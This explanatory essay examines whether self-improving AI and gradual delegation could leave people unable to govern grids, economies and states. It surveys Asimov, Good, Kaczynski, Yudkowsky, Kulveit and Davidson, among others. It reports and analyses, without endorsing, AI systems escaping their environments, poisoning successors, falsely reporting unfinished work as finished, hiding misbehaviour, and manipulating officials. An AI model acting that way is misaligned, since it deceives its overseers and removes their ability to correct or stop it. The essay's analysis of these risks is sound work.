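# Could AI that improves itself make the systems people depend on too complex for them to govern?

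## The question and its origins

People already let software make many decisions in finance, industry and energy, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the work of building better ones. If both trends continue, people could come to depend on systems that change too fast and become too complicated for people to manage. Writers and computer scientists have asked since at least 1950 whether people could govern such systems.

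On an electricity grid, supply has to match demand from second to second, or equipment trips and customers lose power. Suppose a utility hands this balancing to an AI system because the system does it with less fuel and fewer outages than human operators did. Over the next ten years, the utility connects millions of batteries, rooftop panels and car chargers that only the software can coordinate. Operators still sit in the control room, but none of them can follow why the software routes power as it does, and the colleagues who once balanced the grid by hand have retired. The operators can still switch the software off, but that would cause a blackout that nobody knows how to end.

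### The argument in five premises

1. AI systems come to do the work of improving AI.
2. AI systems become better than people at running complex systems such as markets, supply chains and power grids.
3. People delegate those systems to AI because the results are better.
4. The delegated systems grow too complex for people to run.
5. Withdrawing the AI comes to cost more than people can bear.

If all five hold, people lose control although nobody decided to give it up and no machine seized it.

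Premises 2 to 5 can hold without premise 1. If human engineers made every improvement to the AI, the outcome for the utility in the example would be the same. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, describe how AI companies pass research work, the review of that work and, increasingly, decisions about it to AI systems. They argue that the danger of losing control likewise does not depend on a runaway acceleration and could begin to show today.

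Premise 1 affects how fast everything else happens. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a sudden acceleration would leave society less time to steer and adapt. The shortage of time would be worst where protection depends on slow physical work, such as making and distributing vaccines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that self-improving AI would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and public understanding. Each new model would also be a larger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. For example, a grid regulator might have two years instead of twenty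 to notice that manual skills are fading and to pay for a backup.

### Terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI systems. Definitions vary in how much they include. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Ord also counts cases in which people still do almost all the work, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. By Ord's definition the process has already begun, so people who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement "is happening" may only be using the term differently.

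The term "intelligence explosion" is narrower. It means a dramatic speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. Self-improvement does not necessarily lead to one. Whether it does depends largely on a number economists write as *r*, which compares the research labour that better AI adds with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Delegation means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make, with or without a person's approval. It comes in degrees. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between doing work, reviewing it, and making decisions, and the same division applies to the grid. A utility might let software calculate how much each power station should produce, then let a second program check the first, and finally let software choose which power stations to build, with fewer people able to catch a mistake at each step.

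Users are dependent on a machine when withdrawing it would do them more harm than they can bear. Fallback capacity largely determines how close they are to that state. It is the share of the machine's work that people or older systems could take over if someone switched it off. A utility whose staff could balance four-fifths of the load by hand has a fallback capacity of 80 percent. Low fallback capacity doesn't always mean dependence, however. A film-recommendation service may have no fallback, and its customers could still do without it.

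Governing a system means setting its aims, noticing when it fails, correcting it, and stopping or replacing it. This does not require full understanding of the system. A transport minister can ground an airline without knowing how to land an aircraft. But having a button to stop the system is not enough, since the grid operators in the example have one and are afraid to press it.

### How a current AI system is trained and run

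Engineers train current AI systems rather than writing out the rules by which they decide. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and have it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Graders, usually other AI systems, also reward conduct that fits the company's written principles. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the product "grown more than designed" and compares studying it to neuroscience, since researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the network but cannot fully describe what the whole does. An operator who doubts such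 a system's decision therefore cannot look up the reason in its code.

Engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next one until it finishes the task. Agents can run code, operate ordinary computer programs and pass hours of work to other agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, while people still set research priorities and decided which systems to deploy.

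### Where the argument comes from

An early version of nearly the whole argument appears in Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict," the last in *I, Robot* (1950). Four Machines run the world economy, one for each region. Mathematicians calculated an artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeated the process for ten rounds to produce the Machines. The director of research admits that no human can check them. When small errors appear (surplus steel, a canal two months late), the world's Co-ordinator asks a Machine to explain one of them, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

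The officials who nominally run the regions disagree about how much they have given up. One calls his job largely a sinecure. Another insists, "We could do without it, if we had to," though perhaps more slowly and less well, but nobody in the story tests this. A third regards the Machine as a tool that still needs people to think of the right questions, and cites cotton buyers, who grade a tuft by feel and cannot explain how. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines are easing their opponents out of positions of influence, because an economy without the Machines would harm humanity. Disobeying them achieves nothing, since they allow for disobedience in their next answer.

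By the four tests, the people in Asimov's story govern nothing. Yet they are well fed and at peace, so the story is more useful than a tale of hostile robots because it separates the loss of control from the harm that might follow. Calvin also raises an objection available to later critics of the argument, that humanity never controlled its future and was always at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand. This partly corrects the assumption that people had control to begin with. It does less to show that the change is harmless, because people could at least fight over economic policy and reverse it, while Asimov's characters cannot. Asimov also assumes the happy outcome by giving the Machines a built-in law that forbids them to harm humanity, which no current training method can guarantee.

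The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the reasoning behind premise 1. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and welcomed the prospect. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the first such machine early. Good declined even to guess at the principles of the later machines, which would all be designed by other machines.

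Good's inference is sound, but it does not establish how fast machines would improve. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better designers may produce only steady or slowing progress. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often omit this condition, though an essay on Gizmodo includes it. Most of the current dispute is about whether the condition would hold.

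In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that people should never delegate important decisions to computers, even if AI proved possible. He had first-hand experience of delegating work to computers. Diana ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, credits him with the first computerized banking system and with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he based his argument on a distinction between deciding, a computation that can eventually be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment and so draws on things outside calculation, such as emotion. The University of St Andrews' teaching notes, *What computers shouldn't do*, list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he wanted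 to keep from machines.

This position combines two arguments that have not held up equally well. One holds that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. It is hard to test, and a critic can answer that a patient or a defendant may care more about a correct decision than about the inner life of whoever makes it. The other holds that large programs are incomprehensible, so someone may know in general how a program works and still have no idea why it did a particular thing. This second argument does not depend on any view about what machines lack. Rosenberg (1980) devoted an MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, to the problem when programmers still wrote every line by hand. Weizenbaum did not blame computers alone. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he wrote that they had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanistic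 view of human beings. On that account, people delegate partly out of habit of mind and not only to get better results.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, brought the fullest short statement of premises 2 to 5 to a wide public. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the passage from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. His bombs killed three people and wounded many more over seventeen years, and one of them gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he still thought the reasoning in the passage deserved an answer. He was right to separate the two, because Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether his argument about machines is sound.

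Kaczynski begins by supposing that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more decisions because those decisions bring better results, not because people mean to hand over power or machines seize it. As society grows more complex, people eventually can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide." Kaczynski also considers the case in which people keep control of the machines. He expects a tiny elite to hold that control and to no longer need anyone else. This second case matters for the four tests because a system could pass them all for its owners while failing them all for the public.

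The passage shows how a series of sensible choices can lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen, without malice or malfunction. Its extreme opening assumption is not necessary, because machines that were better only at running grids and markets would be enough to start the drift.

Kaczynski's argument is weakest in the inferences between its steps. Whether machines produce "better results" depends on what is measured. A utility that tracks fuel and outages will delegate more than one that also considers the skills its staff are losing, so the drift depends on incentives and could slow or stop. Losing the ability to make each decision also doesn't necessarily mean losing control to machines. Patients cannot operate on themselves, but they still choose, sue and replace surgeons. They can do this because other surgeons can judge the work, and it is uncertain who would judge it if only machines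 understood the grid. Kaczynski also treats "the machines" as a single system that people must either keep or switch off, although a user might replace one system with another or keep an older one in reserve. Switching them off would be "suicide" only if there were almost no fallback capacity and no substitute. The passage offers no evidence on whether real institutions are heading there, and no timescale.

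People who have since taken up the argument fall broadly into three camps. The first, which includes Chan and colleagues, thinks automated AI research could accelerate beyond human control. The second thinks people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even without such acceleration, as AI replaces them in many small steps, a process this camp calls gradual disempowerment. The third expects people and institutions to stay in charge, as John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid did when they replied to Joy that such forecasts leave out society's capacity to respond.

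## The view that self-improving AI would outpace human control

Good left open how fast his intelligence explosion would go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to whom Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement," expected the process to run either very slowly or much too fast for people to follow. The researchers who now give the same warning from inside AI companies rely on a similar loop, and they describe in more detail how speed could make people lose control.

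### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to reinvesting the interest on bonds. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds grows their wealth exponentially. Human researchers already benefit from some compounding, because each generation inherits more knowledge, but their brains stay the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would also improve the thing doing the research. Yudkowsky argued that this loop should either die out, as each improvement made the next one smaller, or accelerate rapidly. He thought progress was unlikely to stay at a pace people could follow, because that would need a law of diminishing returns that was "exactly right."

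One reader pointed out in the comments that the equation gives ordinary exponential growth whatever the value of m, with no threshold between fast and slow, so the outcome depends on a growth rate that the post never estimates. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gentle takeoff while admitting that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He replied that astronomers can estimate how small a region an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing its exact path, and that the range of speeds people can keep up with is a similarly small target. This is a fair answer for a process that might start at any speed, but as the same reader replied, AI starts at human speed because people do the early work of improving it and it relies on the human economy for parts. Progress since then has mostly matched that reader's view, and Chan and colleagues call the last few years rapid but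 largely steady. That does not refute Yudkowsky, who expected a sharp acceleration only when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

His arguments about hardware are less convincing today. He noted that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting or breaking into other people's computers. That was plausible for a clever program on a small cluster. But AI companies now invest a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program did together, so a new model starts out with enormous computing power, and five thousand times more would be hard to find.

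In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used a number from nuclear physics, k, to describe a range of outcomes for self-improving AI. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. They had that much time only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

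For AI, k would measure the return on effort put into improving intelligence. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the world economy speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react. If it is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, and he wrote that nobody understood thinking well enough to calculate k. Fermi could approach the threshold safely because he understood the physics and knew in advance where it lay, and controlling self-improving AI would take similar knowledge. An AI pursuing a goal might also try to get around limits on its resources, whereas uranium does not resist the control rods. Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals.

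Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008 was Robin Hanson, who expected AI to spread as gradually as farming and industry had, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued the gradual side. By November 2026, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This prediction is notable because Christiano had long argued for gradual change, but it remains a forecast.

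### Threats that move faster than defences

Chan and colleagues describe AI systems taking over the work of a company's research staff, with each better system amounting to a larger and faster staff. Their argument does not require an AI that rewrites its own code in isolation. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips have to wait for factories. Once AI reaches the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, they estimate, one company's computers could do the work of at least several million such researchers. On their central estimates, which rest on limited data, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. At that pace, AI would advance as much in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law as it now does in twenty.

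Suppose AI helps one person design a dangerous virus and helps another design a vaccine against it just as quickly. Both designs are information, so faster thinking speeds up both. Once someone releases the virus, it spreads on its own. The vaccine's makers have to test it on volunteers, manufacture it, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. AI could plan the trial in an afternoon, but the researchers would still have to wait to see whether the volunteers fell ill. The attacker also needs a laboratory to make the virus, so the defender's disadvantage is smaller before the release than after it.

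Laws are also slow to change, because people have to argue about what they want, vote, and see how a rule works before they correct it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error." Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the date a constitution sets. Anthropic uses this to explain why most people's lives would change more slowly than the laboratories, but the same delays hold back the tests and laws that people would use to protect themselves.

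Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could keep pace with each other where both are software, though they note that defenders' own procedures may slow them down. There is already some evidence of such delays from Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software. In its first weeks, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and fixing them became harder than finding them. Someone has to check each repair and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker may need only one machine without the repair.

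Much also depends on which abilities AI develops first. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. A test can show whether a program works, but an AI that hides its misbehaviour can look safe. They also describe a better order, in which AI learns to forecast attacks before it can give much help in carrying them out. The same acceleration would then leave people safer.

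### Research that people can no longer check

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by catching errors in review. Automation can weaken both understanding and control. Engineers learn where training code tends to break by writing it, and they get less of that practice if they only approve code written by AI. Eventually a company may have nobody who would recognise a subtle fault, and it may also employ fewer people to look for one.

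*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

AI could also make oversight easier. AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare the change to the arrival of high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software without writing machine code. The comparison is limited because the compiler that translates a programmer's text follows rules that people wrote and can inspect, while an AI reviewer is a trained network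 and may have the same blind spots as the AI it reviews. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and add that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

Poor oversight would matter more when one generation of AI builds the next. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to report unfinished work as finished. Its developer has it write practice tasks for its successor and grade the answers. The model gives good marks to some answers that only look complete, and training reinforces the behavior that produced them. The model also writes the tests meant to catch this fault, and they miss it. The successor has a stronger form of the tendency and trains a third model, while the engineers see only good scores.

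The model in this example need not intend harm. Chan and colleagues also consider a misaligned system, meaning one with aims its developers did not want, that might deliberately "poison" the development of its successors. Anthropic describes a slower version, in which today's rare misbehaviour grows more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control. Neither describes an actual case of a flaw growing this way. Such growth is not inevitable, because developers could train and test each model on material its predecessor did not help make. Flaws accumulate only if each generation adds more than it removes. Anthropic thinks people might fail to build the tools needed to tell whether this is happening.

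Chan and colleagues also fear that AI systems could escape the environments where people run them. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. They suggest that more capable systems might keep running on outside computers as networks that people could not easily shut down. People would then fail the last of the four tests of governing, being able to stop or replace a system, even if the developers knew exactly what had gone wrong.

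### Power without checks

An intelligence explosion could be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, rival companies, opposition parties and foreign armies restrain powerful people only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-act everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack it first. A company or faction with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials one by one.

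Automation inside the state would remove an older restraint on seizing power. Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers, clerks and engineers to carry out orders, and they can refuse. If machines did their work, a leader would need fewer people to agree. Something similar could happen inside AI companies, where Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that having far fewer researchers could leave a handful of people deciding which dangerous capabilities to build.

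Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could preserve some checks on power. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. But a four-month lead would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If the leader progressed ten times faster, it would make more than three years of progress at today's pace in that time. The followers might speed up too, especially if they could copy the leader's methods, so the danger is greatest when one developer automates its research first and keeps the results secret.

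### Anthropic's three futures

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, do not treat a runaway loop as certain. They describe three futures:

- **Progress stalls.** The judgement that makes a great researcher may not come from more data and computing power, or supplies of chips and electricity may run short. Even so, existing AI would go on spreading and changing the economy.
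- **Gains compound while people stay in charge of direction.** AI does most of the development, and people choose the research goals and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
- **AI builds its own successors.** The supply of computing power sets the pace, and people mostly check the work of a laboratory that AI runs.

Favaro and Clark consider a stall unlikely because every ability they measure is still improving. They think the evidence points to the future in which people still set the direction. That future is milder than the one Yudkowsky forecasts, but it may not last long. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark said it was more likely than not that by the end of 2028 an AI system could make a better version of itself "completely autonomously" when asked. Whether a system can do this depends largely on research judgement, which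 Favaro and Clark still consider a human advantage, though a shrinking one.

### Limits the authors concede

Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Clark, Hinton and the others who signed the September paper say an intelligence explosion is far from certain. Shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs could hold it back. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on the risks and timing of an intelligence explosion, and even on whether one is possible.

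Chan and colleagues also concede that rapid progress in AI might not bring equally rapid change elsewhere. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it became generally superhuman, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments, suppliers of specialised materials and regulators. AI might also speed up safety research and help people agree on what to do.

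These limits cast the most doubt on extreme outcomes, such as an AI that transforms industry or escapes all human restraint within months. They do less to reduce the risk that defences will be too slow. The need for experiments would delay both a new weapon and the treatment for its victims. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking could still find flaws in a power grid's software faster than the utility could repair them.

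## The view that gradual delegation is enough to lose control

Even if experiments, factories and regulators kept AI progress slow, people could still lose control of the institutions they live under. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which first circulated in January 2025 and appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They describe much the same drift as the passage in Joy's essay, with no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no AI that plots to take power. They add an account of why institutions serve people, and so of why those institutions might stop doing so.

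### Why institutions serve people

A government that neglects its citizens for long enough runs short of taxes, soldiers and clerks. A company that treats its workers badly loses them, and it can sell only what someone wants to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people explains much of what we usually credit to elections and laws. They distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit ones, which exist because economies and states cannot run without human participation. In a February 2025 post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves human ends, to the extent that it does, mostly because humans are useful to it, and that we should expect it to serve them less once human thinking stops being useful.

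AI could also make existing faults in institutions worse. Institutions already pursue aims that fit human welfare badly, such as quarterly profit, but their staff pursue those aims imperfectly because they bend rules, leak documents and sometimes refuse orders. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, says in its summary of the argument, *Gradual disempowerment*, that institutions may give AI important jobs partly because it follows such aims more ruthlessly than people do.

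Delegation is not in itself a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people as permanently disempowered only if they can no longer shape important objectives, challenge decisions or change the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain that ability. They might still be numerous and rich, and might keep their formal authority. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so anyone who argues that gradual delegation is enough to lose control must explain how people would lose that power too.

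### The economy, culture and the state

People influence the economy as workers, managers and customers. When AI does a job better and more cheaply, the wages for that job shrink or disappear, and the people who did it lose the leverage of striking and much of their spending power. Companies then produce for whoever still has money, possibly other companies. Managers can lose influence even if they keep their jobs. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI's strategy, after which the share price falls because the AI's plan was better. This pressure could begin well before AI can run a company alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete first with teams that combine people and AI assistants.

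In this argument, culture means the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. Until now, culture has depended on people to survive and spread, so a creed that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. AI systems can write and spread ideas without needing food, which removes that limit. The change might start with something ordinary, such as a media company using AI to make its videos harder to stop watching. The same techniques could later sway elections, even if nobody at the company intended this.

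Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and therefore need less from their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI-run companies might be in a similar position. Oil money does not have to ruin a democracy, as Norway shows, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Politicians might also come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, so that their sovereignty became mainly formal.

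People normally use one of these systems to correct problems in another. Voters elect governments that regulate harmful companies, journalists expose officials, and strikes put pressure on employers and governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all three systems at once, so these ways of correcting problems might fail together. Companies that held most of the wealth could pay for lobbying and for the media that voters see. Voters who took their opinions from those media might not ask for anything to be corrected.

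### A worked example

Suppose two companies sell building materials and use the same AI to negotiate their contracts. Each could win 1,000 contracts a week, and the AI gets 2 percent of them wrong. A sound contract earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $10,000. The first company signs whatever the AI agrees to and makes $780,000 a week. The second has managers approve every contract. They catch half of the bad ones, but 40 percent of customers go elsewhere rather than wait, so the company makes $528,000 a week before it pays the managers. The second company will probably drop the approvals or lose its market.

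With these invented figures, human approval pays for itself only if a bad contract costs more than $28,000, even before counting salaries. If the AI improves until it gets only one contract in 200 wrong, the threshold rises to about $114,000. Better AI therefore makes the human check harder to justify financially, even though the mistakes that remain may be the hardest to spot. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the two companies, such as the tenants of a block of flats built with weak cement because of a bad contract.

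The tenants and the laid-off managers could ask parliament to make every company keep human approval, which would remove the first company's advantage. A generation earlier, parliament would have had strong reasons to listen, because wage earners paid most of its taxes and could bring the country to a halt. Now most of its revenue comes from a few hundred AI-run companies, which threaten to move to a neighbouring country without the rule. Citizens can still vote, but many of them live on benefits funded by those companies' taxes, so they have reason to fear the rule too, and parliament abandons it.

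This outcome depends on the threat to move. If the neighbouring country adopted the same rule, moving there would not avoid it, and both parliaments could pass it. The example also assumes that the benefits continue and that voters accept the trade-off. A majority that rejected it could still vote the government out.

### How Christiano's and Critch's scenarios differ

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar decline but attributes it to what AI can learn by trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning improves people's ability to do the first kind of task far more than the second. A police force that used it to reduce complaints and make the public feel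 safer might eventually do so by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain.

For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, that job would also become too hard for people, who would hand it to AI trained on some further measure. Christiano did not expect a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether the new arrangement was worse than ordinary lobbying and corruption.

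In the second half of the essay, training also produces some AI systems that seek influence, because behaving well is an effective way to gain it. They stay useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures that people could not reverse.

Christiano presented both halves as what might happen if developers failed to make AI try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers succeeded. In their scenario, AI systems may follow instructions faithfully, but the instructions come from companies and states that need most people less and less.

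*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario called the "Production Web," which is driven by competition between companies. Software that advises managers gradually replaces them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can convince a court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they cannot shut the companies down because they depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually exhaust the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

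Critch then varies the story. In one version, the companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch concludes that fixing one company or one AI system would do little good, because competition would push others into the same role. On this view, a remedy has to address the competition itself.

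Like Critch, Kulveit and colleagues treat competition as a main reason people delegate. Critch follows its effects mostly through production and trade, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture and the state have failures of their own, which could leave people unable to correct the economy. Their argument does not need Critch's ending, in which companies use up the oxygen. A reader could reject that ending, because the companies' aims would have to be far removed from those of their owners and customers, and still accept that companies that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't. Critch retells the story with several routes to the same ending, but retelling it does not show that any of them is likely.

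### Whether owners and voters could keep control

The most detailed published criticism comes from Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), self-described rough notes, Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to people. Davidson also sees no reason why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, provided their AI was aligned, meaning it did what they wanted.

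Davidson therefore expects aligned AI to leave power with a small group of people. He thinks a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that property lasts only as long as a state enforces it, so people who lived on investments would depend more on the state while it depended less on them. Legal title does not guarantee power either. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends the money. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another reader objected to the royal comparison because English kings gave up their powers under the threat of violence and Charles I was executed, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

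A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Gradual disempowerment* asked for one simple, plausible story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lost power to AI. One of the paper's authors suggested in reply that resistance to giving AI legal rights would be the first safeguard to fail. An AI that could own property would undermine Davidson's assumption that all the income goes to people, but the author did not explain why the current owners would allow it. The claim that *everyone* would lose power remains the least convincing part of the case.

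The claim about most people is better supported. Davidson agrees that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. The outcome would resemble Kaczynski's second case, in which a tiny elite controls the machines.

### Whether aligned AI would warn its users

If AI were honest and highly capable, leaders could ask it where their decisions were leading. Davidson expects it to warn them well in advance and help them reach agreements with their rivals. The slow pace should also help, because people could study the problem as it appeared and have millions of AI researchers work on better alignment.

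In the *Gradual disempowerment* thread, one commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack. For example, a user who doesn't want to question a cherished belief gets an assistant that doesn't challenge it. Davidson reached a similar worry while trying to build the case for gradual disempowerment. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, companies might stop selling candid versions that make their own products look bad, and governments might want AI that justifies an arms race. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still did not rate it a major danger, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might well carry over to other questions.

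Even an honest warning helps only if someone can act on it. In the worked example, an AI might warn the second company that its industry was drifting out of human control. The company could believe this and still lose customers if it kept its managers. Warnings would help the handful of leaders Davidson has in mind more than thousands of competing companies, because the leaders could strike a deal. Christiano also raised the possibility that people who deal promptly with every small failure may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them undertake a larger change.

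Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia. People could reasonably choose such a future, but the choice would be riskier if they could not reverse it, because they might learn only afterwards that the AI was less benevolent than it had seemed.

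### Whether competition would reward reliability

Customers also leave companies that make mistakes. Critch cites policy research that found industries have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards as well as lower ones. He also recommends learning from organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents. In the worked example, the more careful company is better off once a bad contract costs more than $28,000 plus its share of the managers' pay. A law that made companies pay for the harm they did to tenants could raise the cost above that amount.

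Customers who want fewer errors will pay for human approval only while people catch errors that the machines miss. If a second AI caught more of those errors than people did, those customers would have reason to prefer a company without human managers. Competition could then produce very dependable systems while removing the people who could question their purpose.

### Resistance, and how well institutions work now

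Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for showing people hardly resisting their own decline. People have often fought back in the past. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single, worldwide, gradual loss of control less likely.

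This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as settled. It is a weaker objection to the proposed mechanism, because a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could win terms in 2023 because studios could not make films without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance is most likely to succeed while human work is still valuable, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

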